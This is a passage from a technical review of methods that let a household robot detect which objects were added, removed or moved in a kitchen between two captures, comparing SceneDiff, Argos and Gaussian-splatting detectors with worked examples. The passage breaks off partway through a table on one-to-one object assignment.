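Sometimes the two captures don't align at all. In one example from *Argos*, its geometry network, VGGT-Ω, could not register an outdoor scene recorded at noon and at night, and the change detection that followed was poor. Lighting is easier to control in a kitchen, and a robot that switches on the same lights for both captures removes much of this risk.

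Alignment can also fail when the captures share too little of the scene. Wu and colleagues found that reconstruction failed for 2 of 200 everyday video pairs, including one of a petrol station filmed from very different angles. COLMAP failed far more often in the *Argos* test of 220 video pairs. With 32 images from each visit, it produced a reconstruction for 64% of the pairs but located all 32 later images in only four pairs. Using 128 images from the first visit raised the share of pairs reconstructed to 90%, though on average COLMAP still located fewer than half of the later images. Doubling the 128 images brought no improvement.

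Large rearrangements may also cause the software to align the captures on the wrong objects. In a stress test, Wu and colleagues moved all the movable furniture in a room in a similar way. VGGT treated the furniture as fixed and reported the walls and windows as moved. π³ lost some accuracy but still aligned the captures reasonably well. Making tea moves much less of a kitchen, but a similar error could occur in a close-up where a tray of mugs fills most of the image.

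If the report lists walls or worktops as changed, the alignment is almost certainly wrong, because these don't move during the task. Pictures rendered from the old map can also reveal a bad alignment. In one *Argos* example, the view looked sharp, but the direction of the carpet showed that the camera pose was wrong.

The robot can run a similar check automatically by measuring how far apart the two captures place fixed edges and corners in each part of the room. Plain walls are less useful, because a shift parallel to the wall is hard to detect. If the two captures place the edge of the worktop 3 cm apart, a reported 4 cm move of the kettle is weak evidence that anyone touched it. If the error is much larger, the robot should align the captures again or make a new recording. If that also fails, the robot has to report that the comparison failed, because an empty list of changes would imply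 that nothing in the kitchen had changed.

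## Comparing images and geometry object by object

Once the captures share a coordinate frame, the simplest method is to compare them pixel by pixel. In *Street-View Change Detection with Deconvolutional Networks*, Alcantarilla, Stent and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to compare pairs of street images from a camera on a car. Their dataset, VL-CMU-CD, shows each place from nearly the same viewpoint both times. For ChangeSim, Park and colleagues simulated a drone that likewise repeated its first route with slight alterations. If a robot takes a different route, a pixel comparison marks the resulting parallax as change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Geometric Priors for Unaligned Scene Change Detection*, measured this effect on C-3PO, a network for image pairs. On ChangeSim, its F1 fell from 0.40 to 0.27 as they paired images from points further apart on the route.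 Separate routes are harder still. In *Argos*, C-3PO had a change IoU (the IoU for changed pixels) of 72% on VL-CMU-CD and 18% on the SceneDiff videos.

### How SceneDiff compares two images

Comparing whole objects makes the result less dependent on exact alignment, so *Epipolar-Guided Deep Object Matching for Scene Change Detection* (Doi, Hamaguchi and colleagues, 2020) matches objects between image pairs. The SceneDiff detector (Wu and colleagues) also compares objects, but first uses 3D geometry to find where each point in one image appears in another.

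The software takes one frame per second from each video and uses π³ to reconstruct the scene from all the frames together. It then scales the scene to fit a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, so the same settings can be used for a tabletop and a street.

Many frames can't be compared because they show different parts of the room. For each frame from before the task, SceneDiff therefore selects the later frames where, on average, more than half of each image's pixels are visible in the other. It also keeps the later frame with the largest overlap, even if that overlap is less than half.

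For a pixel p in the earlier image, the software calculates the pixel p′ where the same point should appear in the later image. It also calculates the depth D* that the point should have from the later camera. If D is the depth actually found at p′, the depth difference is

E(p) = D(p′) − D*(p′)

Suppose the robot has taken the mug from the draining rack. If the mug were still there, its front would be 1.20 m from the later camera. The camera instead measures 1.50 m, the distance to the tiles behind it. The difference of +0.30 m shows that the camera has a clear view past the place where the mug was, so the mug is gone.

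A negative difference is ambiguous. If a cereal box now stands 0.90 m from the camera, the difference is −0.30 m, but the mug could still be behind the box. SceneDiff therefore discards pixels whose difference is below −0.02 on the cube's scale, a cut-off that allows for some noise. If the reconstruction spans the kitchen's full length of 4 m, one unit is 2 m and the cut-off is −4 cm.

This rule can only reveal objects that are visible in the first image of the pair, so SceneDiff swaps the images and repeats the comparison to find new objects. The table continues the example, with the mug now on the table and the towel on the hob.

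| Pixel | Expected depth | Depth found | Difference | On the cube's scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on rack, before | 1.20 m | 1.50 m (tiles) | +0.30 m | +0.15 | Mug gone from rack |
| Mug on rack, before | 1.20 m | 0.90 m (cereal box) | −0.30 m | −0.15 | Discarded |
| Wall behind table, before | 1.40 m | 1.00 m (mug) | −0.40 m | −0.20 | Discarded |
| Mug on table, after | 1.00 m | 1.40 m (wall) | +0.40 m | +0.20 | Mug new on table |
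| Towel on hob, after | 1.00 m | 1.01 m (hob) | +0.01 m | +0.005 | Almost no evidence |

### Adding appearance and pooling over regions

Depth gives little information about the towel, so SceneDiff also compares appearance. DINOv3 describes the surroundings of each pixel as a list of numbers, called features. The software compares the features at p and p′ using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The appearance difference is 1 minus this similarity. Hidden pixels again don't count.

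Unlike the other two comparisons, a third doesn't depend on finding the right point in the other image. SAM divides each image into regions, and the software averages the features inside each region. For each region, it finds the most similar region anywhere in the other image and subtracts that similarity from 1. This helps when the geometry is poor, but it is weak evidence of whether an object moved, because a moved object may have a perfect match elsewhere in the other image.

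For each region, SceneDiff averages the depth and appearance differences over the pixels and adds up the three results:

score = 1.0 × depth + 0.5 × appearance + 0.1 × region match

Suppose the mug's old place has a feature similarity of 0.5, and the mug on the table matches the old region with a similarity of 0.9. The score is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.41. For the towel on the hob, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.33, nearly all of it from appearance.

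Averaging over a region reduces the effect of small alignment errors. If the kettle is 16 cm wide and the captures are misaligned by 1 cm, one sixteenth of its pixels may land on the wall behind it. If the wall is 30 cm behind the kettle, those pixels have a depth difference of 0.15, but the average for the kettle is only 0.01. Averaging also reduces the difference measured for real movements. If the robot pushed the kettle 4 cm sideways, the average would be about 0.04, compared with 0.15 if it had taken the kettle away.

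Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that depth is not the most important cue, although the weights imply that it is. On everyday videos, using only the depth score reduced the average precision per scene from 22.8 to 12.5. Using only appearance at matching points left it at 22.8, and leaving out only the depth score raised it to 25.4. The researchers suspect that depth is too sensitive to errors in the reconstruction and can't reveal changes in flat or very small objects.

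Geometry is still needed to find matching points and exclude hidden ones. The depth score also improves the outlines. Without it, the overlap between predicted and true changed pixels fell from 39.1% to 34.6%.

### From regions to added, removed and moved objects

A mug may appear in six frames, with a separate score in each, but the list of changes should include it only once. SceneDiff averages each frame's scores over all the frames it is paired with, then transfers them to a shared 3D grid and averages them across viewpoints. It keeps the regions whose final scores exceed a threshold calculated from the distribution of scores in that pair of videos.

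SceneDiff next merges regions that show the same object. For two regions from the same capture, it adds their feature similarity to the share of one region's 3D points that lie close to the other's, and merges them if the sum exceeds 1.4. Neither part can exceed 1, so similar appearance or nearby position alone is never enough. Two views of the mug with a similarity of 0.85 and 70% of their points close together reach 1.55 and become one object. Two identical mugs at opposite ends of the counter reach at most 1 and stay separate.

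The result is one list of changed objects from each capture. SceneDiff pairs objects across the two lists when their feature similarity exceeds 0.7, starting with the most similar pair and using each object only once. Paired objects count as moved. An unpaired object counts as removed if it comes from the earlier capture and added if it comes from the later one.

In the tea kitchen, this should pair the mug on the rack with the mug on the table. If the towel hung flat on the rail before the task and now lies crumpled on the hob, the two views may be too different to pair, and the report would list the towel twice.

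SceneDiff is also designed for semi-static scenes. When Wu and colleagues gave it videos with a person walking through the room, it found the changed objects but also listed the person as moved. The false entry disappeared after they marked the person's outline by hand. A kitchen robot would need a person detector to do this automatically, or it would have to wait until the resident had left.

### The SceneDiff benchmark

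The benchmark from Wu and colleagues has 350 video pairs containing 1,009 changed objects. Seven people recorded 200 of the pairs in places such as homes, offices and shops. They filmed each scene for 5 to 20 seconds, changed up to eight objects, then filmed it again along a different path. The other 150 pairs come from HD-EPIC, a collection of first-person cooking videos, and show changes people made while cooking. These kitchen videos are more like the tea task, and more of their objects are deformable.

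Annotators outlined every changed object in every frame where it was visible, using software that carried each outline from one frame to the next. The software cut the work from about 30 minutes to 10 minutes per pair. The test set has 150 everyday pairs and 100 kitchen pairs, and it shares no physical scenes with the tuning set.

The benchmark has three main metrics:

- *Pixels per image* is the IoU between predicted and true changed pixels.
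- *Objects per image* is the AP for finding changed objects in separate images.
- *Objects per scene* is the AP that counts each changed object once per scene. The outlines, combined across all frames of both videos, must have an IoU above 0.5.

The last metric is much stricter. Suppose the mug covers the same number of pixels in both videos, and a detector outlines it perfectly but reports it as one removed object and one added object. Each reported object covers only half of the mug's pixels across the two videos, so its IoU is exactly 0.5 and it fails. The detector gets one miss and two false alarms.

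The table compares SceneDiff with the best other method for each metric. In the last row, an object counts as found only if the method also identifies the kind of change correctly.

| Metric | Everyday scenes: SceneDiff | Everyday scenes: best other | Kitchens: SceneDiff | Kitchens: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image, IoU | 39.1 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 12.4 |
| Objects per image, AP | 43.8 | 24.5 | 20.9 | 16.8 |
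| Objects per scene, AP | 22.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Objects per scene and kind of change, AP | 18.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

SceneDiff has the highest scores throughout, but they are about half as high in kitchens as elsewhere. Xie and colleagues ran the detector themselves and got similar per-scene scores of 24.0 on everyday videos and 11.6 in kitchens.

They also measured its precision and recall on the everyday scenes, using five frames from each video and a looser IoU threshold of 0.3. Only 34% of the reported changes were real, and the detector found 58% of the real ones. At those rates, it would report about twelve changes in a room with seven, and only about four of the twelve would be real. F1 was 42.9% on these scenes and 33.5% in kitchens. SceneDiff's output is therefore better used as a list of candidates for a further check, such as the VLM check that Xie and colleagues added, than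 as a finished change report.

### Learning the comparison

SceneDiff compares the output of a geometry network using hand-written rules. *Argos* presents a network, also called Argos, that learns the comparison from examples, using information from inside a geometry network called VGGT-Ω. VGGT-Ω has already learned to recognise the same spot from different viewpoints. Its weights stay frozen, so training for change detection can't damage that ability.

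The researchers first checked VGGT-Ω for useful signals by examining its attention, the weights that determine how strongly one image patch draws on others. A patch on a green bottle was strongly linked to the same bottle in other images from that visit, but had no strong links to images from the other visit, when the bottle was absent. A missing link can therefore indicate a change, but only if the place is visible in both visits.

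Argos adds three trainable parts to the frozen network. The first adds information about the camera's position and direction to each patch, which helps determine what was visible in both visits. The second uses cross-attention, which compares every patch from one visit with every patch from the other. The third combines information from four layers of VGGT-Ω and gives each pixel a probability of change. Argos marks pixels with a probability above 0.5 as changed.

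The cross-attention made the largest difference. On a large collection of mostly simulated indoor videos, the change IoU was 48.0% with only the last part, 63.5% with cross-attention added and 68.7% with all three parts. Replacing the frozen VGGT-Ω network with DINOv2, which learned from separate images without 3D geometry, lowered the full design's IoU to 50.1%.

Those videos come from *VSCD* (Yoon and Kim, 2026), which also presents VSCDNet, a network trained to compare videos from different routes. VSCDNet matches each frame with several frames from the other video, but relies on features from 2D images. When trained on all of Argos's data, it reached a change IoU of 19.3% on the SceneDiff videos, compared with 62.5% for Argos, so the extra data alone can't explain the improvement.

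Much of that data is synthetic. The researchers generated three versions of each of 371 simulated homes and rooms by randomly removing movable objects and anything resting on them. Software planned a separate camera route for each version and used the objects' identities to label the changes. This produces exact labels with little work, but removing objects doesn't create examples of small pushes like the kettle's, so Argos could learn about moved objects only from its other training datasets.

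### Argos and SceneDiff on the same videos

The table shows the change IoU on the SceneDiff test videos and on 19 real video pairs recorded for *Argos*, some of them in cluttered workshops.

| Method | SceneDiff videos | Argos's real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Argos, trained on all data together | 62.5% | 47.7% |
| Argos, trained on synthetic data, then real data | 59.9% | 50.9% |
| Argos, trained on synthetic data only | 39.8% | 31.2% |
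| SceneDiff | 30.3% | 32.9% |
| VSCDNet, with extra training on real data | 20.7% | 9.0% |

The gap between 62.5% and 30.3% overstates how much better Argos would be in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Argos was trained on other videos from the SceneDiff benchmark, while SceneDiff uses the benchmark only to choose its settings. On the 19 new pairs, its lead is smaller but still clear. When trained without real videos, Argos does better than SceneDiff on one set and slightly worse on the other, so real videos appear to matter a lot.

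The difference is also smaller by F1 than by IoU. Argos scored 46.0% and SceneDiff 37.6% on the SceneDiff videos, and 41.2% and 35.5% on the new pairs. One likely reason is that large objects dominate the IoU. In a change report, a chair covering 10,000 pixels shouldn't count a hundred times as much as a battery covering 100.

### Mapping changes during a visit

Argos processes at most 64 images at once, which takes 0.59 seconds on a fast desktop graphics card. Argos-SLAM extends it to longer routes by building a map of the current visit piece by piece. For each new piece, it retrieves earlier images of the same places and gives them to Argos along with the new images. In a test with a mobile robot that sent its images to a desktop computer, a new piece was ready every 8.2 seconds on average. Finding the earlier images and comparing them with the new ones took 6.9 seconds, so the system could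 keep up with the robot.

Argos-SLAM also uses the detected changes to reduce the leftover points that appear when a map merges two visits, by removing changed points that belong only to the other visit. In simulation, this removed 42% of the leftover points in single rooms and 14% in whole houses. Tracking errors built up over the longer routes through houses, and the system often failed to find a matching earlier image. The single-room result is more relevant to making tea, but more than half of the leftover points remained.

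### Choosing a detector for the tea kitchen

Both detectors work from ordinary colour images of the two captures, without camera positions or further training. The robot needs access to a powerful graphics card, and the detectors can require a lot of memory. In the speed tests in *Argos*, SceneDiff ran out of memory at 128 images on a computer with 125 GB.

They differ more in what they return. SceneDiff lists objects, each with its kind of change, its outlines and its 3D points, so the robot can work out where the mug was and where it is now. Wu and colleagues used such positions to guide the robot arm in their table-tidying demonstration. Argos returns only a mask for each image, without object identities. It marks the mug on the rack in the earlier images and the mug on the table in the later ones but doesn't link them, so it can't label the mug as moved. If the milk stands in front of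 the kettle, the two may merge into a single marked area.

The times below come from tests on the same type of graphics card, with half of the images from each capture.

| Total images | SceneDiff | Argos |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 32 | 210 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| 64 | 485 seconds | 0.59 seconds |

SceneDiff's times include loading its models, but this explains little of the gap, since a run with two images took 23 seconds in total. Segmentation takes most of the time, at about 4 seconds per image according to Wu and colleagues. With 32 images per capture, the comparison takes about eight minutes, which may be longer than the robot takes to make the tea. The robot could save some of that time by segmenting the images from before the task while it works.

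Argos is fast enough for the robot to check the counter before it leaves and go back for the towel. But its masks need further processing before they can become entries in a change report. One option is to run Argos first, segment only the images it marks, and apply SceneDiff's merging and matching steps to the results. If 15 of the 64 images contain marks, segmentation would take about a minute. However, the report would omit anything Argos misses, and Argos has trouble with small objects in clutter, such as the battery. It is safer to use Argos for quick checks during the task and run SceneDiff on all the images afterward.

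## Comparing scenes with radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

SceneDiff and Argos both have to match each spot in a new image to the same spot in an old image taken from another angle. A radiance field makes this search unnecessary. It is a 3D model that stores the colour of the light leaving each point in each direction, so software can render the scene from any viewpoint. After making tea, the robot takes a photograph and works out where its camera was. It then renders the kitchen as it looked from that position before the task. The two images line up pixel by pixel, so parallax no longer causes false detections.

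### Rendering the old scene

The first widely used radiance fields were neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store the scene in a neural network. To render a pixel, the software queries the network at many points along the camera's line of sight, which is slow. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with many 3D blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Training adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match photographs taken from known camera positions.

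To render a pixel, the software sorts the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and adds up their colours:

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The weight wᵢ is the share of the pixel's colour that comes from blob i after the blobs in front have blocked some of its light. Suppose the line of sight passes through a blob on the towel with opacity 0.8, then one on the oven door with opacity 0.9. The towel's weight is 0.8 and the door's is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, so the pixel has mostly the towel's colour.

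The same weights can render other quantities. Replacing each blob's colour with its distance gives a depth image, and replacing it with a change score gives a map of changes. The sum of the weights, 0.98 in the example, shows how much of the pixel the model covers. The sum is close to zero where the earlier photographs never showed a surface, and several of the methods below leave such pixels out of the comparison.

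### From NeRF to 3DGS-CD

*3DGS-CD* (Lu, Ye and Leonard, 2024) mentions two early systems based on NeRFs. NeRF-Update combined a NeRF with SAM to detect moved objects. C-NeRF trained a separate NeRF on each capture and looked for colour differences that persisted across viewing directions. On a test scene with removed objects, C-NeRF took 3.4 hours to find the changes and reached a pixel F1 of 89%. 3DGS-CD, which uses Gaussian splatting, took 22 seconds and reached 97%. Neither time includes training the scene models.

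3DGS-CD trains a splat model on images taken before the change and renders it from the viewpoint of each new image. It compares the two images using features from EfficientSAM, a smaller version of SAM, and outlines objects where the features differ. An outline in the rendered image shows where an object used to be, and an outline in the new image shows where one is now. 3DGS-CD combines the outlines from several views in 3D and matches distinctive points on the old and new objects. If enough points match, it reports that the object moved. Otherwise, it reports a removal, an addition or both.

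In five real scenes, the method's pixel F1 was between 96% and 99%, and detection took 18 to 58 seconds. It usually needed only four images from after the change, but about 150 to 200 from before it. Lu and colleagues also showed in simulation that a robot arm could use the result to return a mug to its old place. But the method describes every move as a shift and rotation of a rigid object, so it would probably list a crumpled towel twice, as SceneDiff might.

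### Combining evidence from many views

A reflection on a kettle may look like a change from one viewpoint but not from the next, while a missing mug is absent from every viewpoint. Galappaththige, Lai and colleagues (2024) use this difference to suppress false alarms in *Multi-View Pose-Agnostic Change Localization with Zero Labels*. Their method, MV-3DCD, compares each new image with a rendered one, using both the features of a pretrained vision model and local image structure, and keeps only the pixels where both comparisons indicate a change.

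MV-3DCD then continues training the splat model on the new images and gives each blob an additional value for change. Unlike the blob's colour, this value can't vary with the viewing direction, so the model can't reproduce a difference that appears from only a few angles. Letting the change value vary as freely as colour raised the number of falsely marked pixels per image from 879 to 1,257, but lowered the number of missed pixels from 534 to 416. The stricter rule therefore also suppresses some real changes.

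The researchers also created a dataset, PASLCD, with five indoor and five outdoor scenes. Each scene has two before-and-after pairs, one with similar lighting and one with different lighting. The captures have 50 to 109 photographs from before the changes and 25 from after, taken along unrelated paths. The scenes contain 91 changes in total. About 70% involve adding, removing or moving objects, and the rest are changes to surfaces, such as spills, stickers and new colours.

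The main score on PASLCD is the mean IoU of the changed pixels. MV-3DCD scored 0.461 in its original paper and 0.478 in later comparisons. Combining the views improved the score considerably, since the masks from separate images scored only 0.372.

Rendered views improved detection on PASLCD. GeSCD, a detector for aligned image pairs, scored 0.477 when it compared each new photograph with a rendering of the old scene, and 0.181 when it used the nearest old photograph instead.

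### Finding changes while the robot looks around

MV-3DCD needs all the new images before it can start. *Changes in Real Time* (Galappaththige, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents O-SCD, which updates its result with each new image. O-SCD matches distinctive points in the image to 3D points from the old capture, calculates the camera's position and renders the old scene from there. It then adds the pixel and feature differences between the render and the new image to give each pixel a cue c, which is higher where the signs of change are stronger.

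O-SCD doesn't apply a threshold to these cues. It adjusts the blobs' change values to minimise

mean[c × (1 − m)] + log(1 + mean(m)²)

where m is the rendered change mask, with values between 0 and 1. The first term is large if the mask leaves out pixels with strong cues, and the second grows as the mask covers more of the image. For each new image, the software takes 16 small optimisation steps, using that image and earlier ones. It processed 11.2 images per second on a fast desktop graphics card and scored 0.486. With further optimisation after the last image, the score rose to 0.552.

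Those repeated steps took more than half of the computing time. Galappaththige, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *O-SCD++*, replace them with a running average. Each blob has only two stored numbers, its average evidence of change q and the total weight W behind it. If a new image gives the blob evidence e with weight ρ, the update is

W_new = W + ρ

q_new = q + (ρ / W_new) × (e − q)

The weight is close to 1 when the blob is clearly visible and close to 0 when it barely contributes to the image. If three clear views of the hob, with the towel now on it, give evidence of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.7. A reflection that gives 0.9 in one view and 0 in two others averages 0.3.

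A tall new object is harder to handle this way. The milk carton has no blobs in the old model, so its evidence goes to the blobs behind it, which differ between viewpoints. This may be one reason O-SCD++ scores higher when it averages the stored evidence with the cue from the current image (0.575) than when it uses the stored evidence alone (0.526).

O-SCD++ also sets each image's threshold to the value that minimises O-SCD's formula. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would have scored 0.522. It processes 25.6 images per second, more than twice as many as O-SCD. Its score rises to 0.602 if it also gives less weight to parts of the old room that the splat model reproduces poorly.

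Zhu and Julier (2026), in *Learning from Automatic 3D Gaussian Splatting Edits*, make better use of the old model by training on edited copies of it. Their software removes, moves and recolours objects to create labelled examples of changes in that room, then learns from them which image differences indicate a real change. The method, LEGO-SCD, scored 0.676 at 17.2 images per second, after about 3.6 minutes of preparation per scene.

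### Why two models of the same room differ

If the robot trains a splat model on each capture, comparing the blobs directly will show differences even in an unchanged kitchen, because many different sets of blobs can produce the same images. One model may cover a white wall with a few large blobs and the other with many small ones. The blobs vary because training involves random choices and the two sets of photographs come from different positions. Small differences in lighting or exposure also affect the blobs' colours.

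Galappaththige, Lai and colleagues (2026) call these differences drift in *From Pixels to Primitives*. Simply comparing each blob's position and colour with those of its nearest neighbour in the other model scored 0.110 on PASLCD. Their own method, GS-DIFF, first estimates how much drift is normal in the scene.

GS-DIFF measures the distance from each blob to the nearest one in the other model, separately along the surface and at right angles to it. For each direction, it takes a distance that three quarters of the blobs don't exceed. It allows more drift for blobs that the cameras recorded from only a narrow range of angles, since their positions are less certain. In a simplified version with one direction, a blob's geometric change score is

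1 − exp(−d² / 2s²)

where d is the distance to the best match in the other model and s is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 cm, a distance of 0.5 cm gives a score of 0.12, and a distance of 4 cm gives almost 1. If the robot recorded the place poorly and the tolerance is 4 cm, the same 4 cm gives only 0.39. A battery 3 mm thick would score 0.04 even with the 1 cm tolerance, so any useful evidence would have to come from its colour.

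The colour score works the same way, with a tolerance based on typical colour differences between matching blobs. GS-DIFF adds the two scores, gives less weight to poorly recorded blobs and renders the result as a change map. It scored 0.644 without using any pretrained vision model.

Keeping the two scores separate also helps identify the kind of change. A new object usually changes both shape and colour, while a stain changes only colour. GS-DIFF distinguished changes in shape from changes on a surface with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. However, the colour tolerance that lets it ignore differences in exposure can also make it miss a faint stain.

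### GS-POOL and its threshold

GS-DIFF scores each blob separately, although a kettle may consist of thousands. *GS-POOL* (Keren-Gil, Gain and Marais, 2026) first groups the blobs into objects. It uses SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, to outline objects in the photographs of each capture. The software assigns a blob near the visible surface to an outline if at least half of the blob's rendering weight falls inside it. If outlines from different views share enough blobs, the software merges their blobs into one object. The merged objects form an object pool for each capture.

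GS-POOL then collects four kinds of evidence for each object:

- *Geometry* is GS-DIFF's comparison of positions and shapes.
- *Colour* is GS-DIFF's comparison of colours.
- *Semantics* compares features from DINOv3, which the software has attached to the blobs.
- *Photographs* measures how badly the model of one capture reproduces the photographs from the other.

Removing the photographs lowers the score from 0.751 to 0.654, a larger drop than removing any other kind of input causes. The photographs are unaffected by drift between the two models, and they can show that someone has emptied a glass without moving it.

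How much evidence is enough depends on the room, the lighting and the quality of the models. GS-POOL therefore uses objects that appear unchanged as a yardstick. These are the objects whose blobs mostly lie close to blobs in the other model. For each kind of evidence, it calculates what share of the unchanged objects score at least as high as the object in question:

p = (1 + number of unchanged objects that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unchanged objects)

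It then combines the four shares into one score:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)

Suppose the kitchen has 49 unchanged objects to compare with. The towel on the hob scores higher than all of them for colour, semantics and photographs, so p is 1/50, or 0.02, for each of these. The towel is thin, so its geometry score is ordinary, with a p of 0.5. F is then 24.9, compared with 5.5 for an object with a p of 0.5 for all four kinds.

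GS-POOL sets the threshold so that only about one unchanged object would exceed it by chance. With 49 unchanged objects, the threshold would be about 18 if the four kinds of evidence were independent. They are related, so the software adjusts the threshold using the unchanged objects' scores.

One false alarm per capture is still a lot for a report with seven real entries. GS-POOL also requires that the geometry, colour and semantics broadly agree and that the photographs support the change. An object below the threshold can still qualify if at least half of the photographs show a very large difference at its location. These rules raised the score from 0.703 to 0.751. But before any of this, GS-POOL discards the smallest quarter of the objects in the pool, which would probably include the battery.

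### Results on PASLCD

The table gives each method's mean IoU. 3DGS-CD's score comes from O-SCD's tests. "During" means the method produces a result for each image as it arrives.

| Method | What it compares | When | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DGS-CD | New images with the old model | Afterwards | 0.209 |
| MV-3DCD | New images with the old model | Afterwards | 0.478 |
| O-SCD | New images with the old model | During | 0.486 |
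| O-SCD, further optimised | New images with the old model | Afterwards | 0.552 |
| O-SCD++ | New images with the old model | During | 0.575 |
| GS-DIFF | Two models | Afterwards | 0.644 |
| LEGO-SCD | New images with the old model | During | 0.676 |
| GS-POOL | Two models, plus photographs | Afterwards | 0.751 |

3DGS-CD does much worse here than in its own tests, which involved rearranged objects but no spills or colour changes. Its use of Otsu's method to set thresholds may also contribute, because that method relies on values forming two clear groups and fails when changed pixels are rare. Using the same method in O-SCD++ lowered its score from 0.575 to 0.313.

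All of these scores are calculated over pixels, so a method can score well while missing a small object. They also come from scenes that contain changes, so Keren-Gil and colleagues tested three of the methods on pairs of captures of an unchanged scene under different lighting. On average, GS-POOL wrongly marked 1.0% of the pixels as changed, O-SCD 1.5% and MV-3DCD 1.7%. One percent of a 640 by 360 pixel image is a patch about 48 pixels square, several times the area of a battery photographed from 50 cm.

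The PASLCD scores also depend on thorough captures and are unlikely to carry over to short videos like those in the SceneDiff benchmark. Such a video has hundreds of frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same view. If the camera passes the counter only once, the frames don't determine how far away each blob should be. The model can reproduce those frames but give a distorted picture from anywhere else, and a comparison would mark the distortions as changes. This problem affects SceneDiff and Argos less because their geometry networks were trained on many other scenes.

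The old capture needs more images than the new one. In tests on the indoor PASLCD scenes with only five new images, MV-3DCD still had about 1.8 times the IoU of a simple feature comparison. Methods that build a second model, such as GS-DIFF and GS-POOL, need good coverage in both captures.

### When a household robot can afford it

At two seconds per photograph, a capture the size of those in PASLCD would delay the task by about two to four minutes. The computing is less likely to delay it, because the robot doesn't need the finished model until the task is over. On a fast desktop graphics card, the whole process, including building the model of the old scene, took 156 seconds for O-SCD with further optimisation, 479 for MV-3DCD and 824 for 3DGS-CD. The robot could send its photographs to such a computer and carry out the task while the model is being built.

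GS-POOL takes longer because it starts from two finished models. Once the models, outlines and features were ready, the comparison itself took a median of 2.1 minutes. GS-POOL suits a thorough check at the end of the day better than a check after every task.

A robot that works in the same kitchen every day can reuse a stored model. Shortly before the task, it takes a few dozen photographs, detects what has changed since the last visit and updates only those parts. Galappaththige and colleagues did this in 42 seconds, compared with 550 for training a model from scratch. After the task, O-SCD++ can process another 25 photographs in about a second, so nearly all of the remaining time goes into moving the camera.

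For a single job in an unfamiliar room, SceneDiff or Argos is more practical because neither needs a detailed model. Even in a familiar kitchen, the robot needs close-ups of the floor from both before and after the task. If the stored model was built only from distant views, a sharp new close-up will differ from the blurred rendering whether or not there is a battery on the floor.

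## Deciding whether it is the same object

Besides finding which places in the room have changed, the software has to decide whether an object in the later capture is the same one shown in the earlier capture. This step is called re-identification. Suppose the earlier capture shows a kettle at the back of the counter and the later capture shows one at the edge. The change report should list one move if they are the same kettle, or a removal and an addition if they are different kettles.

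Four of the seven changes in the tea kitchen are moves. If re-identification fails for all four, the report lists each move as a removal and an addition, and grows from seven entries to eleven. Failures on unchanged objects can do more damage because there are 53 such objects. If a toaster that stayed in place isn't recognised, the report lists one toaster as removed and another as added in the same spot. Four such failures add eight false entries, which more than doubles the length of the report.

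False matches shorten the report by hiding changes. If the robot threw away one towel and took a fresh one from a cupboard, falsely matching the two would make the report list one move instead of a removal and an addition.

### Evidence of identity

Position is the best clue for objects that stayed in place, but it misleads when another object has taken the same spot, as in the replacements that Xu and colleagues study. Category rules out matching a mug with a kettle but can't tell two mugs apart. Shape can distinguish a tall mug from a short one, and image features capture colours and labels, though these features vary with light and viewpoint. Neighbours also help, since a jar between the toaster and the bread bin is probably the jar that was there before, but a moved object usually no longer has the same neighbours. *SGAligner++* (2025) combines several kinds of evidence to match objects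 between 3D scene graphs, which are maps that also record relations between objects, such as "on".

Objects that look almost alike are the hardest to tell apart. In *Lookalike3D*, Yeshwanth and Dai (2026) trained a network to classify pairs of objects from the same room and category as identical, similar or different. The overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true sets of pairs was 0.65 for identical pairs and for different pairs, but 0.18 for similar pairs, such as two chairs with slightly different armrests. A system with this weakness could easily mistake a similar replacement for the original.

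VLMs can also judge whether two photos show the same object. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, tested this with pairs of photos of household objects. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, improved from 70% to 89% after training on similar pairs. Newer models may do better. The photos come from Amazon reviews, where different buyers may have photographed different copies of a product, so the results are better evidence that VLMs can recognise a product than that they can tell one copy from another.

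### One-to-one assignment

An object can't be in two places at once, so each earlier object should match at most one later object. Suppose the resident also moved a second mug from a shelf to the sink. The table gives invented similarity scores for three objects.

| Before | Mug on table | Mug by sink | Kettle at counter edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on rack | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mug on shelf | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
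| Kettle at back of counter | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

SceneDiff's rule matches the most similar pair first. It pairs the rack mug with the mug by the sink (0.90), then the two kettle entries (0.80). The remaining pair scores 0.50, below SceneDiff's threshold of 0.7, so the report lists the shelf mug as removed and the mug on the table as added. The report therefore has four entries instead of three, and one of the moves is wrong.

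The alternative is to choose the complete assignment with the highest total. Three objects allow six assignments:

| Rack mug goes to | Shelf mug goes to | Kettle goes to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Sink | Counter edge | 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.80 = 2.53 |
| Sink | Table | Counter edge | 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 2.20 |
| Sink | Counter edge | Table | 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.50 |
| Table | Counter edge | Sink | 0.85 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.50 |
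| Counter edge | Sink | Table | 0.30 + 0.88 + 0.30 = 1.48 |
| Counter edge | Table | Sink | 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 1.15 |

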